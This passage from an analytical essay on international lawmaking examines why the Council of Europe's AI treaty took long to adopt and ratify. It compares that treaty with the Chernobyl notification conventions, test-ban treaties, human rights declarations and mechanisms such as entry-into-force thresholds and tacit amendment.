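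The early drafts covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". They also gave individuals specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. Stoyanova shows that the July 2023 draft dropped direct coverage of private actors and nearly all of these rights. That draft kept a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, but the final treaty no longer calls this a right.

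Under Article 3(1)(a) of the final text, the treaty applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that decides benefit claims under a government contract. Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private activity, such as selling a chatbot to the public. Each party must address the risks this activity poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it can choose how. It may apply the treaty's main principles and duties to private actors, or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can amend the declaration later.

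The duty to address these risks is binding, but the Council of Europe (2024) explains in its commentary that governments can meet it with administrative or voluntary measures and don't need to pass new legislation. A government could therefore argue that a voluntary code for companies, like the G7's, was enough to comply.

Only three signatories had made declarations under Article 3(1)(b) by October 2026. Norway committed on signing in September 2024 to apply the treaty's principles and duties to private actors. The EU made the same choice when it ratified, and will carry out the duties through its AI Act, which covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures, but did not say which. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed without declaring a choice and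 can wait until they ratify, so it is still unclear what the treaty would require of most leading AI companies.

Governments could adopt the treaty because they let each party decide this question for itself. The negotiators limited the legal risk of this gap by letting each government fill it with its own declaration. Abbott and Snidal's reasoning implies that such gaps would appear mainly in non-binding texts rather than in treaties.

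The treaty's binding force was probably one cause of the dispute. Most of UNESCO's delegates had resisted weaker language on businesses because their text was non-binding, and the G7 had quickly produced a code for companies. But the Council of Europe keeps states' negotiating positions confidential, so the public record doesn't show which governments would have accepted the early wording in a declaration. Civil society groups cited by Stoyanova thought the involvement of countries such as the United States had diluted the safeguards. The American refusal to sign the Paris summit's statement suggests that a government opposed to regulating companies may also resist a non-binding text.

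The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, disliked the compromise, having always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. It approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024 but regretted the imbalance, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. It also called on governments to accept, when ratifying, that the treaty's principles and duties apply fully to private actors, as Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* reports. The ministers adopted the compromise a month later.

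The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. In July 2023, civil society groups had opposed blanket exemptions for both. Governments may have wanted the security exemption because the treaty is binding, but the defence exemption follows from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which already excludes defence from its work. The treaty also exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the work on a frontier model before its release would probably be exempt.

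### One ratification in two years

Ten governments and organisations signed the treaty on the day it opened. By mid-June 2026 it had 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, five other countries and the EU. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed the same 21 on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026.

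Article 30 requires five ratifications for the treaty to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. After the EU ratified, the treaty therefore needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

Once the treaty reaches the threshold, three months must pass, and it then takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if the four missing ratifications had all arrived in the last week of October 2026, the three months would have ended in late January, and the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027. That would be more than two and a half years after adoption, compared with a median of 1.86 years for the non-intellectual-property treaties in Knowledge Ecology International's corrected data.

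The EU's part in the treaty makes the threshold harder to reach. None of the 27 EU countries has signed in its own name. The EU's ratification would apply across its territory for matters within its powers, but it counts as only one ratification and not towards the three required from member states. Unless EU countries join individually, those three must come from the 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, but more than two years after the treaty opened for signature, none had ratified it.

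The EU's approval shows that ratification can be slow even without much opposition or a need for new legislation, since the EU planned to rely on its existing AI Act. The European Commission proposed signing the treaty on 26 June 2024 (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024), and the member governments agreed in late August. The Commission did not propose ratification until 3 June 2025, nine months after the EU had signed (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265*, 2025). The EU ratified the treaty eleven months later (Council of Europe, 2026). By contrast, the same institutions had approved the Bletchley Declaration five days after receiving the final text.

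### How much time a declaration would have saved

If the ministers had adopted a declaration instead of a treaty on 17 May 2024, the formal procedure would have ended that day. By 23 October 2026, the treaty had taken 29 months longer, and the difference will grow until it enters into force.

The time that a declaration would certainly have saved before adoption is much shorter. Agence Europe describes the Parliamentary Assembly's opinion as indispensable for a Council of Europe treaty, but the Assembly voted during the nine weeks between the committee's approval and adoption, and the ministers would have needed some of that time to approve a declaration. A declaration would also have avoided the work on the final clauses, which took up at least part of one meeting.

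How much more time a declaration would have saved depends on how much of the bargaining came from the treaty's binding force. UNESCO took 24 months from mandate to adoption, and the Council of Europe took 56. At UNESCO's pace, a declaration would have saved 32 months before adoption, or 61 in total so far. This estimate is very generous, because UNESCO's members had already decided on a recommendation and a date for adopting it when they began, while the Council of Europe's members spent the first two years working out what kind of legal framework they wanted.

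A declaration might have had different content. Without legal duties at stake, the delegates would have had less reason to remove companies and individual rights from the draft, and perhaps no reason to add the choice in Article 3(1)(b). Part of the negotiating time therefore went on making the text acceptable as law, and the final text was less specific than the initial draft.

### What the extra time bought

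One defence of the long process is that it brought in more participants. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe joined its 46 members and the EU in the negotiations, and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part as observers. The eleven included the United States, Canada and Japan, whose cooperation matters more for AI than that of most Council members.

Only five of the eleven had signed the treaty by October 2026. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru had not. More countries, including China, backed the Bletchley Declaration on the day it was issued than had signed the treaty by then. Countries that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only once it is in force and all the parties have agreed to invite them, according to a treaty office note by the Council of Europe (2025). New Zealand faced no such restrictions when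 it joined the Bletchley Declaration. Some countries have meanwhile chosen another treaty. Brazil, Russia and Serbia were among 29 that signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to create a World AI Cooperation Organisation, as AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports.

The argument that delay improved the drafting is stronger. The treaty's definition of an AI system comes from the revised OECD text of 8 November 2023. If the committee had met its September deadline, it would have had to use an older definition or write its own. According to the explanatory report, the EU adopted its AI Act on 13 March 2024, one day before the committee approved the treaty. By then EU negotiators knew what their own law would require, which reduced the risk of accepting a treaty that conflicted with it.

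These benefits came from finishing later, and most of them did not depend on the text being a treaty. States could have updated a non-binding text from 2022 with the new definition in 2023, as the OECD did with its own recommendation, but a treaty from 2022 would have needed a formal amendment. Finishing late therefore helped the treaty more than it would have helped a declaration.

The extra time did not make the duties more precise. Stoyanova concludes that the negotiations lowered the concrete level of protection. But she also argues that general wording need not mean weak obligations, because governments must apply the treaty consistently with human rights law, and the treaty's principles can help develop that law. The treaty creates no new human rights, and governments must already respect existing ones when they use AI.

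The treaty would require its parties to assess the risks of AI systems, document them and provide remedies, and it would create a Conference of the Parties to follow up on implementation. It is more demanding than the AI summit declarations, none of which has a comparable set of legal duties. However, the treaty has not yet entered into force, so the duties do not yet apply and the Conference has no formal role.

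## Why are some treaties fast and some declarations slow?

The Council of Europe took 56 months to get from a mandate to an adopted treaty on AI. In 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did the same for a treaty on nuclear accidents in 128 days, and that treaty entered into force a month later. Some non-binding texts have taken more than twenty years, and governments have abandoned others. We can't tell from such exceptions which form is quicker on average, but they help identify what else affects a negotiation's speed.

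### A treaty five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours and announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for two draft treaties, one on notifying other countries of an accident and the other on helping a country that has had an accident.

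Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August 1986 and adopted the drafts of two treaties by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The IAEA's General Conference adopted the treaties on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident needed the consent of only three states, which they could give by signing, and it entered into force on 27 October. It now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

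### Where the draft came from

The experts had earlier work to draw on. In the mid-1960s, IAEA members had worked on a treaty about emergency assistance but decided they could not achieve it. They returned to the subject after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. Rautenbach, Tonhauser and Wetherall, three IAEA lawyers who reviewed the treaties twenty years after Chernobyl, report that governments saw the benefits of a binding agreement but thought negotiating one "would take time". The governments therefore decided to write advisory texts first, which might later serve as the basis for a treaty.

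Those advisory texts took longer than the later treaties. The Board approved the work in September 1982, and the IAEA published guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and on notification in January 1985, 28 months after the approval. Much of that time was spent waiting, as one group of experts prepared the assistance text in April 1983 and another did not meet to work on the notification text until May 1984.

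The notification guidelines, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), supplied much of the convention's technical content.

| Subject | Guidelines, 1985 | Convention, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| When to notify | A release may cross or has crossed a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same, with the same phrase |
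| The accident | Facility, time, nature and possible development | The same, plus location and cause |
| The release | Its characteristics | The same in more detail, plus its predicted behaviour |
| Surroundings | Weather and water conditions, monitoring results, protective measures | The same |
| Contacts | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Joint emergency plans | Prepared together and tested in exercises | Left out |

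The Board had told the drafters to take the guidelines into account, and the IAEA's staff prepared draft treaties before the experts arrived. Australia's expert called these drafts invaluable. The experts could therefore spend less of their four weeks on what a warning should contain and more on which accidents it should cover.

How long the convention took depends on the starting point. It took four months from the Board's request, more than four years from the June 1982 expert meeting that recommended the guidelines, and about twenty years from the failed attempt of the 1960s.

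### Why guidelines were no longer enough

In *Information exchange and mutual emergency assistance* (September 1986), IAEA staff members Collins, Emmerson and Phuong discussed the earlier reluctance to make formal arrangements. They thought officials regarded guidance as good to have but unlikely to be needed, so it tended to be filed away and forgotten. Countries had applied the IAEA's recommendations unevenly. Collins and colleagues argued that turning the most important guidance into treaties would make it better known as well as binding.

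The Soviet Union had taken part in the May 1984 meeting that drafted the notification guidelines, but this did not lead it to warn its neighbours two years later. The guidelines only recommended what neighbouring states might put into agreements with one another, and included no direct request for a state to warn its neighbours.

Governments had also treated reactor safety as a domestic matter. Rautenbach and colleagues point out that a power plant, unlike a ship or an aircraft, stays in one country. Fallout across much of Europe made that view hard to defend. Many governments knew before the accident that they might need help. In a 1982 survey described by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, 44 of 56 countries said they might not be able to deal with a major radiation accident alone.

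Countries with nuclear industries had a further reason to accept duties quickly. Italy's expert in Vienna said it would be difficult and inadvisable to keep developing nuclear power without public support. Verdier argues that governments accept the burden of a treaty to prove they are serious. That applies here, although these governments were trying to convince voters as well as one another.

The new duties were also fairly light. Several pairs of European neighbours had already signed agreements on notification, and Australia's expert thought the conventions merely built on existing principles of international law. No government had to change how it ran its reactors. Governments took much longer to agree on that harder subject, adopting the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after the accident.

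### The question that took until the last day

The experts disagreed most about nuclear weapons. Most of them wanted governments to report any accident with cross-border effects, including those involving weapons and weapons tests. The United States objected on national security grounds. Until the day before the meeting ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one.

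On the last day the experts agreed to add Article 3, under which states "may" notify others of accidents that the main duty does not cover. The convention's legal duty to notify therefore covers military reactors, but notification of weapons accidents is voluntary.

This dispute is unusually direct evidence that legal force can slow a negotiation. The American expert said several times during the meeting that the United States would voluntarily report every accident that might have effects abroad, but would not accept a legal duty to report those involving weapons. The experts could probably have settled this sooner in a declaration, but that would have saved little time because the whole meeting lasted only four weeks.

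The experts left other problems unsolved. Canada, Portugal and Switzerland complained that nobody had properly defined "radiological safety significance", so a government that has just had an accident must judge for itself whether the accident meets the threshold. Luxembourg's expert doubted that the country would sign the convention on assistance, because it did not settle who was responsible for the damage. Leaving difficult questions open helped speed up the treaties, as it did the Bletchley Declaration.

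### Ten days in Moscow, or almost five years

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 seems to have been even faster. American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks in Moscow on 15 July and initialled the text ten days later. The three countries signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October, after all three had ratified it. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

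However, the same three governments had opened formal talks on ending nuclear tests in Geneva on 31 October 1958. Counting from that date, they took almost 57 months to agree on a text, slightly longer than the AI treaty took from mandate to adoption. A third possible starting point is 27 August 1962, when the United States and Britain presented a draft limited to the three environments that the final treaty covers. From then, agreement took 11 months.

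The earlier talks had failed mainly over underground tests. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors into the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders suspected the West of wanting to spy. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering two or three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted at least seven.

The negotiators finished quickly in July because they left out underground tests. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had announced on 2 July that the Soviet Union would accept this limited ban. The main question was therefore nearly settled when the delegations arrived, and they had a Western draft to work from. It took until 1996 for governments to adopt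 a treaty that also bans underground tests.

The small number of negotiators also helped. France and China were not at the talks and refused to sign the treaty. Either might have blocked it if the three powers had needed their agreement. More than 100 other countries joined the treaty without having helped write it. A small group can produce a widely accepted treaty if other countries like the finished text well enough to join.

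### Twenty-two years for a declaration

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is non-binding. A UN working group of five independent experts drafted it between 1985 and 1993, consulting closely with indigenous representatives. In 1995 the UN Commission on Human Rights set up a second working group, in which governments negotiated over the experts' draft. By the end of 2004 this group had provisionally agreed on only two of the 45 articles.

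Governments disagreed about whether indigenous peoples had a right to self-determination, which some feared would encourage secession, and about their rights to land and natural resources. Many indigenous representatives did not want governments to weaken the experts' draft. The UN had hoped to adopt the declaration by the end of 2004, during its decade for indigenous peoples, but governments faced no penalty for missing this date. Fearon noted the same weakness in deadlines that trade negotiators announced for themselves.

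The deadlock ended after the working group's chair wrote a compromise text and governments started voting. The new Human Rights Council adopted the text in June 2006 by 30 votes to 2. African governments then delayed it in the General Assembly until the drafters added a safeguard for the territorial integrity of states. The Assembly adopted it on 13 September 2007 by 143 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four had endorsed it by the end of 2010.

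Governments had reason to take the wording of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples seriously, because courts could cite it even though it was not binding. The Supreme Court of Belize did so in a judgment on Maya land rights on 18 October 2007, five weeks after the General Assembly's vote. Shaffer and Pollack would expect states to bargain hard over such a text.

A treaty on the same subject was much quicker. The International Labour Organization convened experts in September 1986 to revise its 1957 convention on indigenous populations. Its annual conference adopted the new treaty, Convention 169, in June 1989, and it entered into force in September 1991. The process took five years, less than a quarter of the time the declaration took.

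This does not show that choosing a treaty saved time, because the ILO's delegates started from an existing convention and could adopt the new one with two thirds of the votes. Indigenous organisations had much less influence there than at the UN, and many objected to the result. Only about two dozen countries have ratified Convention 169, while 143 voted for the declaration. Giving fewer people a say can speed up negotiations and still leave most governments unwilling to accept the outcome.

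### Two codes that governments never adopted

The UN tried to write a code of conduct for transnational corporations, companies that operate in several countries. A working group of governments began negotiating in 1977 and produced an incomplete draft in 1982. Talks continued until 1992, when the UN gave up. Developing countries mainly wanted rules for companies, while Western governments also wanted rules protecting companies from the countries they invested in, such as rules on compensation for seized property.

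This is an imperfect example of a slow non-binding text, because the choice between two legal forms added a dispute among governments over whether the code should be binding.

A smaller group of countries had dealt with the subject much faster. The OECD set up a committee on investment and multinational companies in January 1975 and adopted voluntary guidelines for these companies in June 1976. Its members were mostly wealthy countries where many of these companies were based, so they had less to argue about. The UN's code was meant to settle the dispute between those countries and the rest of the world.

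The code of conduct for outer space activities failed for a different reason, a dispute over whether the talks had a UN mandate. In December 2008 the EU approved a first draft of voluntary measures to prevent collisions, debris and harmful interference with satellites. It then consulted other governments and revised the text several times. In July 2015 more than 100 countries sent delegations to New York for what the EU intended as negotiations. Many of them, including Brazil, China, India and Russia, objected that the UN had given no mandate, and the meeting ended without agreement.

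Some governments also disliked parts of the text, such as a reference to self-defence in space. But the objections to the procedure made it hard even to start bargaining over the wording. The EU had not sought a UN mandate, which probably saved it time in 2008 but led to the agreement's failure in 2015.

### Why consensus is slow in large groups

For most of their history, all three slow texts depended on consensus, which normally means that no government formally objects. Consensus gives each government a chance to hold out for better terms. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) shows with a model why this causes more delay in larger groups.

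In the model, n parties divide a benefit worth 1. At the start of each round, every party can commit to rejecting any offer below a certain share. A government might do this by sending delegates with strict instructions. A commitment holds with probability ρ and otherwise fails, perhaps because new evidence gives the government an excuse to back down. One party, chosen at random and released from its own commitment, then proposes a division, and the others vote. If they reject it, everyone waits for the next round, when the benefit is worth less.

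Suppose there are three parties and all must agree. If each demands so much that the proposer can satisfy only one committed party, they reach a deal unless both of the other parties' commitments hold. The chance of a deal in each round is therefore:

1 − ρ²

If ρ is 0.8, the chance is 36 per cent and a deal takes 2.8 rounds on average. All three would do better if everyone asked for less, but none gains by lowering only its own demand.

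The parties can also make moderate demands and agree in the first round. This is stable only if nobody is tempted to ask for more. A party that raises its demand gains if at least one of the other commitments fails, because it can take the share this frees up. If they all hold, it loses, because there is no deal in that round. The gamble pays when the chance of at least one failure among the other n − 2 responding parties is greater than one half. Agreement in the first round is therefore possible only if:

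ρ^(n − 2) ≥ 1/2

As the group grows, somebody else is more likely to give way, so holding out becomes more attractive. ρ has to be at least 0.5 with three parties and at least 0.98 with forty.

Long gaps between sessions make the problem worse because more commitments can fail before the next vote. If commitments fail at a rate of λ a year and sessions are t years apart, ρ equals e^(−λt). Putting this into the condition above gives the longest gap at which immediate agreement is still possible:

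t = ln 2 / (λ × [n − 2])

The table assumes that a commitment lasts one year on average, so λ is 1.

| Number of parties | Longest gap between sessions |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 8 months |
| 10 | About 32 days |
| 40 | About 7 days |
| 62 | About 4 days |

In the model, longer gaps always create some risk of delay. When the gaps are shorter, the parties may agree at once, but they may also get stuck making excessive demands.

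The cases fit this reasonably well. The 62 experts in Vienna stayed together for four weeks, and in that time several governments backed down from positions they had committed to. Washington changed its expert's instructions, Iran dropped a threat to block the consensus, and Spain dropped a threat to stay out of the convention. The governments negotiating over indigenous rights, by contrast, usually met once a year for a couple of weeks. Those discussing the space code met in May and November 2013, in May 2014 and then not until July 2015.

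In the model, delay disappears under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires every vote but one. Anyone who demands too much risks being left out, so the parties compete to be included. The indigenous rights declaration moved much faster once governments could outvote the objectors. At the World Trade Organization, which works by consensus, a single member held up an agreement on access to medicines past its December 2002 deadline.

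The model doesn't include legal form, so it predicts the same delay for a treaty and a declaration that 62 governments must all approve. It also assumes that the parties divide a fixed benefit, know one another's interests and cannot walk away. In practice, consensus is less of an obstacle because governments can let a text pass without supporting it, as Italy did in Vienna when it reserved its position on the scope of the notification convention. They can also stay out, as the United States and Britain did at the Paris AI summit.

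### Comparing the five cases

| Text | Time taken | States negotiating | Conflict over content | Decision rule | Outside deadline or crisis | Ready draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | 4 months from the Board's request | 62 | Mostly limited to weapons | Consensus | Chernobyl, then a conference in September | Yes, based on guidelines |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 10 days in Moscow, 57 months from 1958 | 3 | High until they dropped underground tests | All three | Public fear of fallout, but no fixed date | Yes, from 1962 |
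| Indigenous rights declaration | 22 years | All UN members by the end | High: self-determination and land | Mostly consensus, then votes | None with consequences | Yes, from 1993 |
| Code for transnational corporations | Abandoned after 15 years | 48 at first, later open to all UN members | High: duties and protection of companies | Consensus | None | Only an incomplete one |
| Code for outer space activities | Stalled after 6½ years | More than 100 | Over procedure and some content | Consensus sought | None | Yes, from the EU |

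Disagreement over content fits the results best. Both treaties moved quickly once negotiators had removed or softened the most divisive question. In the slow cases, governments could not do this without defeating the purpose of the text. For example, they could easily have adopted a declaration on indigenous rights that left out land, but it would have been of little use to the people who had asked for it.

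This reasoning may be circular, because a long negotiation will look contentious in hindsight. A better test would measure conflict at the start, for example by counting the provisions that governments disputed in their first written comments.

The number of states explains less about negotiating speed than the statistics on trade agreements might suggest. Sixty-two governments finished the Chernobyl conventions in four weeks, while a text that began with five experts took more than twenty years. A ready draft doesn't guarantee speed either. The space code had one, but many governments saw it as somebody else's text. The drafts for the Chernobyl conventions came from an organisation to which all the negotiating governments belonged, and experts from 19 of its members had prepared the notification guidelines.

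A crisis helped in 1986, but only because governments had a draft, a conference date and a limited question to answer. The earlier crisis at Three Mile Island produced only guidelines, perhaps because its effects did not cross a border.

These cases show that a non-binding text is not always faster, but they cannot show how much legal form matters, because they were chosen as exceptions. If declarations were faster in nine out of ten comparable pairs of texts, 200 pairs would still include about 20 in which the treaty was faster, and a list of only those 20 would make treaties look fast. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of five factors, since the two fast cases differ from the three slow ones in several ways at once.

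### When a declaration becomes the draft of a treaty

In December 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration of legal principles for the use of outer space, which, like the IAEA's guidelines, later helped to speed up a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty on the subject in June 1966, and much of the final treaty's wording came from the declaration. The Assembly endorsed the Outer Space Treaty that December, and it entered into force in October 1967.

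In the invented figures used earlier, a non-binding text that came before a treaty had to halve the cost of negotiating the treaty to be worthwhile. The IAEA's guidelines may have come close to that on the technical details. But a non-binding text can't spare governments a dispute that they avoided when they wrote it. The guidelines were written for nuclear facilities and hardly covered weapons, so they reduced the cost of that argument much less.

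Human rights law shows how long that remaining dispute can last. The UN needed about two years to draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1948. Many governments wanted to put the same rights into a treaty, but the Assembly did not adopt the two resulting treaties, known as the covenants, until December 1966. They took effect ten years later.

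This is the strongest example here in favour of a declaration, because the UN negotiated both the declaration and the covenants on the same subject. Legal force explains part of the difference in speed. For the covenants, governments had to decide how precisely to define each right, who would monitor compliance, and whether economic rights such as the right to education belonged in the same treaty as freedom of speech. But the UN also grew from 58 members to 122 between 1948 and 1966, and many of the new members had recently been colonies and wanted the covenants to include a right to self-determination, which the 1948 declaration had not mentioned.

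## Can a treaty be designed to take effect and change quickly?

Negotiators choose how many states must consent before a treaty takes effect. The two human rights covenants were slow to take effect partly because each needed 35 ratifications, whereas the Early Notification Convention needed the consent of only three states. Negotiators can also let states join by signature alone, allow a treaty to apply before it is formally in force, or agree in advance that later changes will bind states without new ratifications.

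### How many states must ratify, and which ones

The United Nations handbook on final clauses gives examples of how many states must join a treaty before it can take effect, ranging from two for a 1956 convention on slavery to 60 for the statute of the International Criminal Court. Once enough have joined, states usually wait another 30 days to 12 months, which gives them time to pass any laws they need.

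Negotiators may also require particular kinds of states to join before a treaty takes effect. The Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. It took effect within eleven months of its adoption. Governments adopted it on 12 December 2015 and met both conditions on 5 October 2016, and it entered into force 30 days later, on 4 November, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement, Entry into Force* (2016).

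The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, is still not in force. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Under Article XIV, it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in the treaty have ratified it. These are the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty.

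By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the CTBT, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023. Nine were still missing on 9 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

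Both thresholds were meant to bring in the states that mattered most. But no country produced enough emissions to block the Paris Agreement by itself, whereas any of the 44 can block the test ban. Suppose each of the 44 independently has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within ten years. The chance that all of them do so is:

0.95^44 ≈ 0.10, or 10 per cent

If the treaty needed any 40 of the 44, its chance of taking effect would be about 93 per cent. In practice, states' decisions are not independent, because rivals often wait for each other, and a list of named states gives each of them a reason to wait.

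The Paris Agreement differed from the test ban in more than its threshold. It let each government set its own target for cutting emissions, and President Obama could join it without a vote in Congress. The US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999.

Governments run the CTBT's monitoring stations provisionally, but they cannot use its short-notice inspections until the treaty is in force. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association says that the available monitoring data are inconclusive, and inspectors might have settled the matter. Still, fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades, so a treaty can coincide with a large change in behaviour without being in force.

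Demanding thresholds for entry into force are useful because a government may refuse to give up nuclear tests unless its rivals do too. There is less need for them in human rights treaties, since a government's duty not to torture prisoners doesn't depend on who else has joined. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo 2014), a student paper that coded 74 treaties, found that only one of 21 human rights treaties required ratification by a particular group of states.

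Negotiators can protect themselves against a threshold that turns out to be too high. The 2001 International Cocoa Agreement required ratification by countries with 80 per cent of cocoa exports and 60 per cent of imports. If the threshold wasn't met by the deadline, the governments that were ready could meet and put the agreement into force among themselves. They did so in London on 4 June 2003, with effect from 1 October. The CTBT also provides for conferences, but the governments that attend can only look for ways to speed up ratification. They cannot waive the requirement that every listed state ratify.

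A low threshold, by contrast, can let a treaty take effect without the states it most needs to bind. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments adopted in July 2017, needed ratification by any 50 states and entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A low threshold also doesn't guarantee speed. The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs only five ratifications and had one after two years.

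### Joining by signature

The Tampere Convention of 1998, on telecommunications in disasters, has a typical clause for consent by signature alone. Article 12 lets each state sign and be bound at once, sign first and ratify later, or join later without signing. A government choosing the first option should say so clearly, because the UN otherwise assumes that a signature is subject to ratification.

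The Early Notification Convention also let governments choose between a binding signature and one subject to later ratification, so it could take effect a month after adoption. But the UN handbook describes binding signatures as rare in modern multilateral treaties. A government that needs its parliament's approval has to wait for the vote whichever option it uses, so the clause saves time only if enough governments can commit without a vote. It doesn't disadvantage the others, because the faster option is voluntary.

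### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

The best-known case is the 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining. Industrialised countries objected to the mining rules in Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which was due to enter into force on 16 November 1994. On 28 July, governments adopted an agreement that changed those rules. Under Article 7, states would apply the agreement provisionally from 16 November if it was not in force by then.

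The drafters made provisional application the default. Any state that had consented to the agreement's adoption in the General Assembly had to apply it unless it notified the UN otherwise. The new rules therefore took effect 111 days after adoption, on the same day as the convention they changed. The agreement did not formally enter into force until July 1996.

Governments don't use provisional application often. A United Nations account of its practice counts 1,733 registered treaties subject to it, or about 3 per cent of the total. One obstacle is national law. Article 7 of the seabed agreement required states to apply it only in accordance with their own laws. When Colombia joined the Vienna Convention in 1985, it entered a reservation to Article 25 because its constitution did not recognise provisional application and left the approval of treaties to Congress. Other governments may be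 able to apply only those parts of a treaty that need no new legislation.

Negotiators can make provisional application more acceptable by limiting it to the most urgent duty. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention let states start observing the ban in Article 1(1) as soon as they ratified, while the rest of the convention took effect only after enough states had ratified.

### Framework treaties and protocols

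All these devices bring the first text into effect sooner. Changing it is a separate problem, and most treaties rarely change. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) found that governments had never formally changed 62 per cent of 371 environmental treaties from 1945 to 2015. Some of these treaties may not have needed changing, and the count leaves out informal changes, such as the resolutions that have supplemented an American convention on sea turtles since 1996.

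The most common type of formal change was a protocol, a further treaty that adds to an earlier one. Governments first adopt a framework treaty and leave the specific duties to a later protocol. For example, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985 without agreeing on cuts to any chemical. The cuts came in the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987.

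Negotiators finished the protocol without waiting for the framework to take effect, which happened a year later, on 22 September 1988, according to a note in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). They set a target date of 1 January 1989 for the protocol, provided that eleven parties that accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals had joined by then. Enough did, and it took effect that day, 15 months after adoption.

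But a protocol is still a treaty, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Governments agreed on a framework for climate change in 1992 and on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until February 2005. It first had to be ratified by industrialised countries that together accounted for 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Once the United States had refused, the others could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, so Russia could delay the protocol's entry into force.

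### Changes that bind without new ratifications

Governments can avoid ratifying every change to a treaty's technical rules by putting those rules in an annex and agreeing on an easier way to amend it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has tried both ratification and an easier procedure on the same subject.

Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, an amendment could take effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Governments had to write the changes into a new SOLAS convention in 1974, which entered into force in May 1980, more than 13 years after they adopted the 1966 amendments.

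The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules, which reverses the effect of silence. The procedure has four steps:

1. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, enlarged to include all parties to the convention, adopts the amendment by two thirds of those present and voting.
2. Governments have two years to object, or a shorter period that the committee sets, with a minimum of one year.
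3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

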